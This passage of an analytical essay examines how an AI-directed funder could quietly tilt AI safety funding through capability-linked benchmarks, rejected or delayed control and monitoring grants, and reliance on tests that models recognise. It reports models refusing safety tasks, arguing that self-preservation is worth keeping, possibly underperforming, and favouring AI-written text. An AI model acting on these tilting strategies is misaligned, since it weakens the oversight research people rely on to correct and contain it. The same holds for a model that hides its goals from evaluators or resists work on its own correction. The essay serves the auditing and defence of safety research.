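An AI model can pass a safety test because it is safe, because the test measures something other than safety, or because the model behaves differently during tests. An AI-directed funder could support evaluation research generously and still leave people unable to tell which explanation is right, just by preferring tests that a capable model passes whatever its goals are.

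### What a pass is worth

A test catches a flawed model only if the questions bear on the flaw and the model behaves during the test as it would elsewhere. Let *v* be the chance that the test would catch the flaw in a model behaving as usual, and *n* the chance that a flawed model does behave as usual when tested. The chance of catching the flaw is then

*d* = *v* × *n*

If *v* is 80% and *n* is 50%, the test catches 40% of flawed models. Perfect questions would raise that only to 50%. If flawed models always behaved well under test, even perfect questions would catch none of them.

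A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the degree to which a score supports claims about the trait being tested. Low construct validity means a low *v*, so a pass is weak evidence of safety. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) distinguishes construct validity from ecological validity, which depends on whether the test setting resembles real use and therefore affects *n*.

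BBQ, a popular test of social bias, illustrates the difficulty. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell from the passage. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. A higher score could therefore mean that a model is less biased, or only that it reasons better. Yet companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

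### Safety scores that rise with ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) had already found this problem in much of the field. The paper combined each of 26 chat models' results on ordinary ability tests into one capability score, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. About half of the benchmarks were closely tied to general capability and to the computing power used in training. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

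| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

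A developer could raise its ETHICS score just by training a bigger model. A high score shows that the model can identify what people consider wrong, and a misaligned model could do that too. An AI-directed funder built on a highly capable model could therefore expect to do well on such tests regardless of its goals. It would be more likely to do badly on benchmarks like the one for sycophancy, where the more capable models did worse.

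Ren and colleagues point out that a close link between a trait and capability suggests the problem will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers might do more good elsewhere. The trait can still be important, and a weak link doesn't prove that a benchmark is good.

They also warn that researchers have an incentive to present capability work as safety work in grant applications. A funder that favoured capability-linked tests would therefore have plenty of applicants.

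### Weaknesses that later reviews found

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such estimates or tests, readers can't tell whether the top model on a leaderboard is better or ranks first by chance.

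Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% tested only known risks defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, which usually don't reflect how serious each failure is. About a third listed the risks they left out. Fixed questions about known risks are unlikely to reveal a goal that nobody has thought to ask about.

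Safety benchmarks with the same label also tend to disagree. Desai and colleagues found, for example, that correlations between tests of refusal were often close to zero or negative. They caution that safety concepts may have several sides, so weak agreement doesn't prove that a test is badly made. But if several tests of refusal rank the models differently, the funder can affect which models look safe by choosing which test to support.

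Another audit, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), examined HELM Safety, a public suite that combines several benchmarks into one score. It focused on the four sets of questions most relevant to whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them the average pass rate was 92% to 94%, which left little difference between models.

The fourth set, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%, but its score reflected more than one trait. The set mixes 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer scenario and 100 to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppose one model refuses every copyright request and 167 of the other 298, while another refuses no copyright requests and 267 of the others. Both would score 67%, although the first refuses only 56% of the non-copyright requests and the second refuses 90%.

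### Models that recognise tests

Better questions can't rule out the third explanation for a pass, which is that the model behaves differently under test. Frontier models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the same company's older ones.

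These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, but the model may not think about whether it is being tested without that prompt. The researchers also had to assume that the models answered honestly, and the real conversations in the study came from public collections that may not resemble a company's usual traffic.

Some models mention the possibility of a test without being asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes results from Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 50.6% of samples. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this recognition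 and the short time it had for testing. Apollo had raised a similar doubt about Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025).

A model's written reasoning doesn't always show that it is aware of being tested. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the underlying model had significant awareness of tests but didn't always put it into words.

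Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments that altered models' awareness of being tested. In some, safety-relevant behaviour changed, but by amounts and in directions that varied between models. In another, the answers of open-weight reasoning models changed little or not at all. Anthropic says awareness has only modestly affected the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 5, although that model voices it much more often than its predecessors did. So *n* may often be fairly high for present models, but it is not safe to assume it will stay high.

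A model's ability to recognise tests can make its failures ambiguous too. In UK AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercise, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access. Astra often considered in its reasoning whether the setting was simulated, and UK AISI couldn't yet tell how much this affected its actions. This matters because a model that attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake is less worrying than one that would attack real ones.

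### What stronger tests cost

Evaluators can make a test harder to pass for an AI that lacks the trait it measures, but each method has a drawback that a funder could cite when rejecting a proposal.

Keeping the tasks secret is one way to ensure that a model hasn't seen them in training. OpenAI got a similar effect by writing some of Astra's alignment tests after training had ended. One test checked whether the model would look for a way round a barrier such as an access error. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

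Secret tests are expensive to maintain, because evaluators have to replace tasks that leak or end up in training data. Outsiders also can't inspect the questions, so mistakes may go uncorrected for longer. Desai and colleagues had to exclude benchmarks whose data weren't public, so they would not have examined a secret test. A funder committed to open science could reject a secret test on principle.

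Realistic settings make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, restored the conversations and files, and had Astra do the next step with simulated tools. Another model compared simulated runs with the originals and mistook the simulation for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the runs.

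Few outside researchers could repeat this, because they have no access to a company's private records. They would also need a very large sample. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour. At that rate, a university team with 1,000 tasks would have a 53% chance of seeing no serious cases.

Even without private data, long tasks are expensive to run. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running one model through a set of software tasks once costs between several hundred dollars and more than $2,200. At $2,200 per run, testing 50 models ten times each would cost $1.1 million. Short questions are far cheaper, so a funder could reasonably prefer them.

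Independent testers have less reason than the developer to want a good result, but they need the developer's permission to test its models. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for comparison. A funder could decline such a project because no applicant can guarantee access. If an AI-directed funder pays the testers, they may be independent of the developer, but their next grant may still depend on a model they might have to test.

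Finally, evaluators can check a test on models with known flaws. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the animals biologists study in laboratories. If a test passes a model deliberately made deceptive, its other passes deserve less trust. The Alignment Project's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* calls for a wide variety of such models so that researchers can compare alignment methods on them.

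Good model organisms are hard to build. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) compared several candidates on three criteria, and none fully met all three. Planted flaws may also be easier to detect than natural ones, as in blind auditing exercises. This work is still scarce. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the makers of one tool that automatically writes behavioural tests had validated it on only a small set of model organisms.

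### A leaderboard or a check on an existing test

Suppose an evaluation programme can fund only one of two proposals.

The benchmark team wants $600,000 to write 5,000 questions about twelve kinds of harm, test 50 models and publish a leaderboard. The model that chooses the grants would be one of the 50, so the programme could present the project as a way of holding itself to account.

The planted-flaw team wants $150,000 to find out whether a popular benchmark works. The team would train 60 copies of an open model. Twenty would show a harmful habit everywhere, 20 would show it only in what looks like real use, and 20 would have no planted flaw. The team would then run the benchmark on all 60 and count how many of each kind failed.

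A conscientious reviewer might score the proposals like this, out of five.

| Criterion | New benchmark | Planted-flaw study |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 5 | 2 |
| Feasibility | 5 | 3 |
| Track record | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 8 |

The reviewer could defend all these scores. Developers and journalists would use the leaderboard, while the study would produce one paper about somebody else's test. Writing questions and running models is routine, but a model may not learn a planted habit as the team intends. Benchmark papers also attract many citations, so their authors tend to have stronger records.

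Adding a criterion for how much the result could change people's confidence in a model might not reverse the decision. If the benchmark scored 2 on it and the study scored 5, the benchmark would still lead by 16 to 13. The study would win only if the new criterion had more than twice the weight of each of the others.

Yet the study could estimate how often the benchmark catches a flawed model, an estimate most benchmarks lack. Suppose the benchmark fails 16 of the copies that misbehave everywhere, three of those that misbehave only in apparent real use, and one of the sound copies. Then *v* would be about 80% for flaws that appear everywhere, but the test would catch only about 15% of models that behave differently when tested. A developer could treat a pass as fair evidence about consistent misbehaviour, but as very little evidence about misbehaviour that a model hides during testing.

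Twenty copies of each kind are enough to expose a bad test, though a reviewer might object that they are too few. If the benchmark passed all 20 copies of one kind, people could be 95% confident that it catches fewer than 14% of models with that kind of flaw. Bean and colleagues similarly argue that a small, well-designed set of questions can have higher construct validity than a large one and cost less to run.

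Checking validity needn't take much computing, either. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 chips, or roughly $3,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, though collecting and analysing the results takes far more staff time. They have published their data so that others can check new benchmarks cheaply.

Human funders have sometimes sought this kind of work. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy marked with a star "backdoors and other alignment stress tests", in which researchers plant a hidden flaw and test whether standard methods catch or remove it. Grants could be as small as $50,000, so a study of this size would have qualified.

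If the programme made the same choice round after round, the field would have plenty of leaderboards and hardly any estimates of how informative a pass is. The programme would also look successful, because scores would rise each year as models' general ability improved.

### From scores to release decisions

Developers use test results to decide when to release a model and to support safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. OpenAI now requires Astra-class models to pass alignment tests before its staff can use the models widely. If such a test is weak, a misaligned model can pass it, and the result can then be used as evidence that the model is safe.

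Suppose that ten of every 100 models a developer builds are unsafe, and safe models always pass. A test that catches 90% of the unsafe ones lets one through, and a test that catches 30% lets seven through. The pass rates would be 91% and 97%, so the developer couldn't tell from those figures alone which test was weak. The weaker test might be more popular because it would delay fewer releases.

A decision to release a model can depend on these results. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI found that the model's written reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour. OpenAI was still confident in releasing Astra because its alignment tests indicated that Astra respected restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The card also includes Apollo's warning that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in its own tests proved little. OpenAI had other evidence, including the replayed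 coding tasks. When it counted only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol.

Anthropic didn't publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of extreme scenarios because the model's responses had often identified them as tests. In its explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic said it didn't trust the model's behaviour in those scenarios to represent what it would do in reality. Li and colleagues want developers to report how recognisable each test is alongside the results, so that readers of a safety case can take this into account.

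Regulators face the same difficulty with less information. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including poor incentives and the risk of gaming. The paper cautions against relying on benchmark results alone in policy decisions. If an AI-directed funder had paid for most of the available tests, a regulator might have little other evidence.

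### The case for public benchmarks

Public benchmarks are useful even when a pass proves little. Yu and colleagues criticise them, but also say that they reveal vulnerabilities and have clearly helped the field develop. A developer can run one after every change to a model and quickly see whether a known problem has returned. Anyone can repeat the test, which makes it harder for a company to exaggerate its results. And a model that gives dangerous instructions when asked directly has a problem, whatever the overall score means.

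Some benchmarks also measure what their designers intended. Researchers created over-refusal tests to identify models that turn down harmless requests, which ordinary refusal tests can't show. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher refusal scores tended to do worse on over-refusal, as expected if the tests measure different things.

The critics also depend on public benchmarks. Stewart and colleagues could audit HELM Safety because it publishes scores for each question, and the planted-flaw team would need an existing benchmark to study. A funder that backs a large benchmark may simply want to give the field something everyone can use and improve.

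A tilted funder could even use the criticisms in this section to justify ending all funding for evaluations. Desai and colleagues foresee that people might use their findings to argue against safety testing, and say they want to strengthen it.

As with the frontier interpretability proposal, a revised application would make the funder's reasons easier to judge. The benchmark team could offer to spend $50,000 of its $600,000 testing its questions on models with planted flaws. The project would keep its leaderboard and cost the funder nothing extra.

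## How could control and monitoring research lose money without being attacked?

Interpretability and evaluations might reveal that a model is misaligned. Control researchers assume that it may be misaligned and try to stop it from doing serious harm. Monitoring provides much of the information they need. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions, then trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* points out that people also need to investigate incidents afterwards.

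This is where a misaligned AI would have the clearest motive for a tilt. An AI that does what people intend loses little when they check its work, because the checks seldom block anything it is trying to do. A schemer could lose the chance to act on its hidden goal, even if nobody ever found out what that goal was. The research could also pay off soon. Its proponents argue that developers could control early powerful models without any fundamental breakthrough, so the results might arrive while the AI choosing the grants was still in use. (An early AI that feared its successors might still support limits that applied only to them.)

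The AI wouldn't need to criticise the research. It could just keep preferring something else.

### Why nobody misses a rejected proposal

Rejecting a good proposal is harder to notice than funding a bad one. When a funded team misses its milestones or publishes weak papers, someone asks why the funder chose it. A rejected proposal leaves only a form and a score. Each team knows only about its own rejection, so ten rejected control teams may each conclude that they wrote a poor application.

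When money is short, a funder can also truthfully explain any rejection by saying that it could not fund every good proposal. Suppose a programme receives 60 equally good proposals, 12 of them on control, and can fund 30. An unbiased funder would support about six of the control proposals. A biased funder that supports only three can point out that it also rejected 21 good proposals on other subjects. A random draw would select three or fewer control proposals about 5% of the time, so one such round is weak evidence of bias.

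Some funders have money to spare. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on its 2025 call, with substantially more available if it received enough good applications. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a 2026 report on a summit, says that participants broadly agreed that a lack of talent, not money, was holding the field back. A funder in this position can't cite a tight budget when it rejects proposals, so it has to say that the work fell short. An AI directing the funding could still hold control proposals to a higher standard than others, and leaving the money unspent would look prudent.

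### Respectable reasons to spend less

An AI-directed funder wouldn't have to invent objections to control research, because thoughtful people have already published several.

One reason to stop funding this research is that AI companies will pay for it themselves. An agent that damages a customer's systems is bad for business, and OpenAI already studies what makes its models' written reasoning harder to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases. After AI agents broke out of tests and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, companies moved quickly to contain them, according to *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026).

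But Verma also argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends more research on monitoring, so even people inside the companies don't think the problem is solved.

The field's history also weakens the case for leaving this research to companies. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, trace AI control to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that relied on philanthropic funders. Google DeepMind endorsed the approach later. If those funders had waited for companies to do the work, the research might have started later. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer can have an incentive to understate what its model can do, which gives it less reason to search for hidden abilities.

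A deeper objection is that control gains time but doesn't solve alignment. In *The case against AI control research*, John Wentworth (2025) describes developers first building AI of roughly human ability and later superintelligence. Supporters of control hope that people can use the early AI to work out how to align the later one. Wentworth accepts estimates of 2% to 20% for the chance that an early AI schemes successfully, but thinks that most of the danger lies elsewhere. Much like Bowkis and colleagues, he worries mainly that the early AI will produce flawed research that looks sound, which he calls "slop". A company that trusted this research could build superintelligence without having solved alignment. Control wouldn't prevent this, because it could happen even if the early AI weren't scheming.

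Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of control's main proponents, called this a reasonable account of control's limitations, but he still wasn't convinced it should receive less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thinks stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale would reduce the risk quite reliably. He also considers getting useful research out of scheming AIs part of the control agenda.

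Another commenter illustrated the disagreement with made-up numbers. In the example, the first stage carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the second a 99% risk, leaving a 0.9% chance of surviving both. Spending an extra $1 billion on control halves the first risk to 5% and raises overall survival to 0.95%. Spending it on alignment instead cuts the second risk to 98% and raises overall survival to 1.8%. With these numbers, the gain from alignment is 18 times the gain from control.

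The commenter concluded that both fields deserve billions, but the model implies funding alignment first. Each billion roughly doubles the odds of surviving the stage it is spent on, and a doubling adds most where survival is least likely. Alignment therefore remains the better investment until the second stage is as safe as the first. The odds of surviving the second stage would have to rise from 1:99 to 9:1, an 891-fold increase that takes nearly ten doublings, or about $10 billion. A funder who believed the model would give control nothing until that money had been spent on alignment. If both stages carried a 10% risk, the same funder would split the money equally.

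Honest funders could therefore choose anything from nothing to half, and the debate hasn't narrowed the range much. About eight months after his original post, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their main disagreement but hadn't argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming by early AIs to be unlikely or relatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Some commenters also worry that control could do harm by preventing small disasters that would have alerted people to the larger problem. Another commenter suggested that controlled AIs could help produce convincing evidence of the danger, which would alert people with much less harm.

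A related objection is that control won't hold for much stronger systems, and proponents of control largely agree. Many control methods depend on overseers, either people or weaker AIs they trust, who aren't too far behind the model they oversee, so proponents don't expect these methods to be enough for a vastly superintelligent AI. They want them to last until people have trustworthy AIs that can take over safety research. A safeguard that works for three years is worth having if people build such AIs in that time, though nobody knows whether they will.

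Outsiders also lack access to the strongest models and to the systems in which companies use them. A funder has good reason to reject a team that can't run its experiment, but it can sometimes remove the obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access to frontier models.

Finally, a funder could see control as engineering that needs no fundamental breakthrough, and conclude that developers should hire more engineers and leave research grants to scientists. Developers may be able to install a safeguard without research, but many monitoring techniques are new and UK AISI describes their effectiveness and limits as "poorly understood", so research is still needed to find out how well they work.

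### What experts rank highly

O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 experts to rate research areas in their own fields from a list of 105. For each area, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with two statements: that solving its problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and that $10 million over two years would bring clear progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives a score out of 25, and 76 areas had enough ratings to rank.

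| Research area | Rank | Score | People rating it | Variance of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 19.7 | 9 | 0.47 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 17.5 | 7 or 8 | 0.44 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 14 | 17.4 | 14 or 15 | 0.45 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 17.0 | 4 | Not reported |
| Foundations of interpretability | 55 | 11.6 | 7 or 8 | 1.92 |
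| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 10.9 | 6 or 7 | 2.56 |

The experts' ratings for monitoring typically fell about 0.7 points from the average, compared with 1.6 points for circuit analysis. A funder that avoided areas where experts disagreed would therefore have a much better reason to avoid circuit analysis than monitoring.

Control's rank depends on four people's ratings. If one of them had rated its importance two points lower, control would have fallen from 15th to about 30th. Ratings were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favoured their own research. The wording also favoured work that could show results within two years, which probably helped monitoring and hurt theory.

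However, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that only 15% of the summit survey's 59 respondents picked technical safety research when asked for up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. It came tenth of 14 options, behind areas such as advocacy and policy. Respondents also leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, although those who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more.

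A critic in the comments estimated that the people invited to the summit represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk, and found the question about resources ambiguous. Even if we accept the result, it is about technical safety research as a whole, so it doesn't justify cutting control research while protecting interpretability.

Some expert bodies don't rank the types of safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report from a 2025 conference, lists monitoring and intervention after deployment as one of three broad types, alongside building trustworthy systems and assessing their risks. A funder could cite it to support almost any division of money among the three.

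### Testing whether the funder argues evenly

Since experts disagree this much, a low budget for control is weak evidence of a funder's motives. Checking whether the funder applies the same objections to the areas it favours gives better evidence. Each of the five objections above also applies to other kinds of safety research.

| Objection to control research | Other work it applies to |
|---|---|
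| AI companies will pay for it | Tests that companies run before releasing a model |
| It buys time without solving alignment | Evaluations, which measure a problem but don't fix it |
| It won't hold for much stronger systems | Interpretability methods developed on small models |
| Outsiders lack the access it needs | Realistic evaluations and interpretability of frontier models |
| It is engineering more than science | Building benchmarks and leaderboards |

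Commenting on *The case against AI control research*, one reader objected that several of Wentworth's worries applied to every kind of safety research. Wentworth agreed that some other fields had the same problems to some extent. He also doubts that most practical alignment methods would carry over to superintelligence. A funder that shared his views would therefore cut much more than control. If a funder quoted him when rejecting control proposals but generously funded interpretability on small models, it should explain why it treated them differently.

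An auditor could test this by listing the reasons a programme gave for rejecting control proposals, then asking experts which of those reasons also fit proposals on other subjects. The experts shouldn't know which proposals were funded. Suppose one reason was that companies would probably pay for the work, and the experts find that this applies to 20 control proposals and 30 evaluation proposals. If the programme funded four of those control proposals and 15 of those evaluation proposals, then proposals with the same weakness succeeded 20% of the time in control and 50% of the time in evaluation.

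The evaluation proposals may have been better in other ways, so the auditor should ask what made up for the weakness and whether any control proposals had the same strength. People also argue inconsistently, often without noticing, so the programme's figures are more informative when compared with those of human reviewers who judged the same proposals.

Rejecting proposals for opposite reasons is another warning sign. A funder might reject one control proposal because companies already do similar work, and another because no company would adopt it. Both reasons can be fair, but if they recur, the auditor can ask the funder to say in advance what it would support, as with frontier interpretability.

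A funder can argue even-handedly and still have a hidden goal. A rule that all research must hold for superintelligence would exclude most control work even if the funder applied it consistently. But the rule would also exclude much of the other research the funder might want to support, and people could debate the rule openly.

### What a late grant is worth

A funder can also give control research its full share of the money, but late. Timing matters because frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than UK AISI expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

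Suppose a monitoring method will stop working *W* months from now, the research to develop it takes *R* months, and the funder waits *D* months before paying. People can then use the method for

*W* − *R* − *D* months

or not at all if the result is zero or less. If *W* is 48 and *R* is 24, a prompt grant buys 24 months of use, and a six-month delay reduces that to 18. If the method will stop working after only 30 months, a prompt grant buys six months of use and the same delay leaves none. The grant costs the same in every case, and the team may do excellent work.

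Some of the loss from delayed funding is permanent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Research that arrives after a developer has settled on a design can't inform that decision. A team that wants to track how monitoring changes from one model to the next may lose its baseline if the developer withdraws the older model. Small teams may break up during the wait because researchers who need a salary take other jobs.

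If a misaligned AI cared only about how long it stayed in use, a long enough delay would serve it as well as a rejection. It would also look better, because a table of grants by subject would still show control research receiving its full share. The delay could come from an extra review, a request for more detail or a decision to hold the proposal until the next round, all of which can look like diligence.

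Honest funders sometimes have good reasons to wait, such as when a new model may soon make a planned experiment obsolete. Pachocki and colleagues expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, so a careful funder might wait for methods that don't depend on it. The same test of consistency applies here, because interpretability and evaluation projects also study models that developers soon replace. An auditor can compare the time from application to first payment across subjects, counting only proposals of similar size and complexity. If control teams wait eight months and everyone else waits three, the funder should be able to explain the difference.

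## Do present models show the traits that such a tilt would need?

A model that deliberately tilted grants would have to object to certain safety research, act on the objection covertly and keep doing so over hundreds of decisions. Some recent models have openly refused to help with safety research, but testers at UK AISI haven't caught one sabotaging it unprompted. The evidence is better for habits, such as favouring AI-written text or working for a grader's approval, that could tilt a programme without any hidden goal.

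### Open refusals, no covert sabotage

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. Another AI played the users and made up the results of the model's commands. Every task gave the model a chance to undermine the research by doing the work badly. Some tasks were a little like grant selection, such as choosing among monitors that would flag suspicious activity.

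The researchers varied the purpose of the work and whether it would change the assistant itself or a different model. Some tasks were meant to make a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report its users to the authorities, and others had ordinary aims such as improving its maths.

None of the runs contained confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few, but people who read a sample of those judged every one in the sample to be a false alarm.

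However, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused the safety tasks. In some refusals they argued that self-preservation or whistle-blowing can be appropriate and is worth keeping. In others they objected to taking part in their own training without human oversight, or said the task was too far-reaching and offered recommendations instead. GPT-5 didn't show this pattern, and Opus 4.1 refused much less often.

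Only the first of these objections concerns which research should happen. A model that considers self-preservation worth keeping might give a low score to a project that would remove it, and would probably say why. A model's objection to taking part in its own training leaves that training to people, which is nearly the opposite of what a schemer would want.

Switching the research target from the model itself to a different model made no overall difference to how often it refused, though a self-protective model should also refuse more often when the research would change it. The purpose of the research did make a large difference, so the refusals look more like learned ethical views than self-defence.

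The results may also overstate how often these models object to safety research. Souly and colleagues chose the safety topics partly because earlier versions of Claude had reacted unusually to them. The AI that ran the test was instructed to look for misalignment, and it sometimes gave a harmless task a worrying slant. In one case it turned a project on maths performance into one on doing pupils' homework for them.

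But models refused in real work too. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help one of the researchers format descriptions of the test scenarios, saying it didn't want to assist research involving deception. In another project, a written explanation of why the research mattered persuaded Sonnet 4.5 to help but didn't persuade Opus 4.5.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a larger follow-up that tested four newer Claude models in 297 scenarios. None of the models sabotaged the research unprompted, and the two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused. In the full paper, Kirk, Souly and colleagues report that all four sometimes only partly completed tasks. That may just reflect limited ability, although deliberate underperformance would look much the same.

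If a model went through 297 independent scenarios without sabotaging any, we could be 95% confident that its rate of sabotage in such scenarios was below about 1%. At that rate, sabotage would affect at most about three of a programme's 300 decisions on average, which is too few for much of a tilt. But the bound applies only to behaviour under test, and all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

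The fall in refusals is also ambiguous, because the newer models may either no longer object to the research or object without saying so. Nothing in the results favours the second explanation, but if it were true, funders would have lost a useful warning sign.

Some models have helped with safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten alignment failures in other models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, public benchmarks measured success, so poor work would have been easy to spot, and grant selection has no such quick check.

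### A shared taste for AI-written text

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The final version of the study covered products, scientific papers and films. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the study's 21,828 valid choices in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. All five models in the study chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time. Human judges chose them only 36% of the time.

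The preference was much weaker for paper abstracts, which are closer to grant proposals. On average, the models chose the AI-written abstract about 61% of the time.

The same five models wrote the descriptions and judged them, so Żatuchin could check whether each model favoured its own writing. Let *y*ᵢⱼ be the share of choices in which model *j* preferred model *i*'s text to the human one. The analysis splits this into

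*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + γ[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, *a*ᵢ is how much the judges as a whole favour model *i*'s writing, *b*ⱼ is how much model *j* favours AI writing in general, and *e*ᵢⱼ is noise. γ applies only when a model judges its own text. The estimate of γ was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the study found no clear sign that models favour their own writing over other models' writing.

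The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. That company has an interest in the answer. Newer studies cited in the paper have mixed results. In one, 20 models judged pairs of equally good answers, and eight favoured their own answers while nine rated their own lower. Others found that models favour text from their own family by 3 to 12 points.

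Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, trained models to have different characters and had them judge the same stories. The models only slightly favoured stories written by models of their own character or family, but a judge's character did affect its scores. Upgrading the model that scores proposals could therefore change which proposals get funded, even if neither version favours its own writing.

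A preference for AI-written text could unintentionally favor research topics whose applicants use AI more. Suppose that drafting with AI raises a proposal's score by 0.4 standard deviations, and that 80% of applicants in one subject do it, compared with 40% in another. The first subject's average advantage would be 0.16 standard deviations, close to the smaller tilt in the earlier worked example.

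The order of the texts also affected the models' choices. In the runs that recorded this effect, position alone decided a median of 40% of items. Some models mostly chose the first text, and others mostly chose the second. A programme that always compared proposals in the same order could favour one group for reasons unrelated to their content.

Epoch AI, a research group, found a more worrying kind of self-preference, in which models preferred their own output to better human work. The group gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, and judges them by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch reported the self-preference from a later round of these tests, in which none of six models met the standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

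This preference could come from poor judgment rather than loyalty to other AI models. A model that misses an important point when it plans a project may not notice when a proposal misses the same point, and may not give credit to a proposal that gets it right. An AI-directed funder with this weakness would favour projects that resemble its own ideas.

### Working for the grader

A reward-seeker behaves just like a model that does what its developers intend, as long as the automated grader used in training rewards what the developers want.

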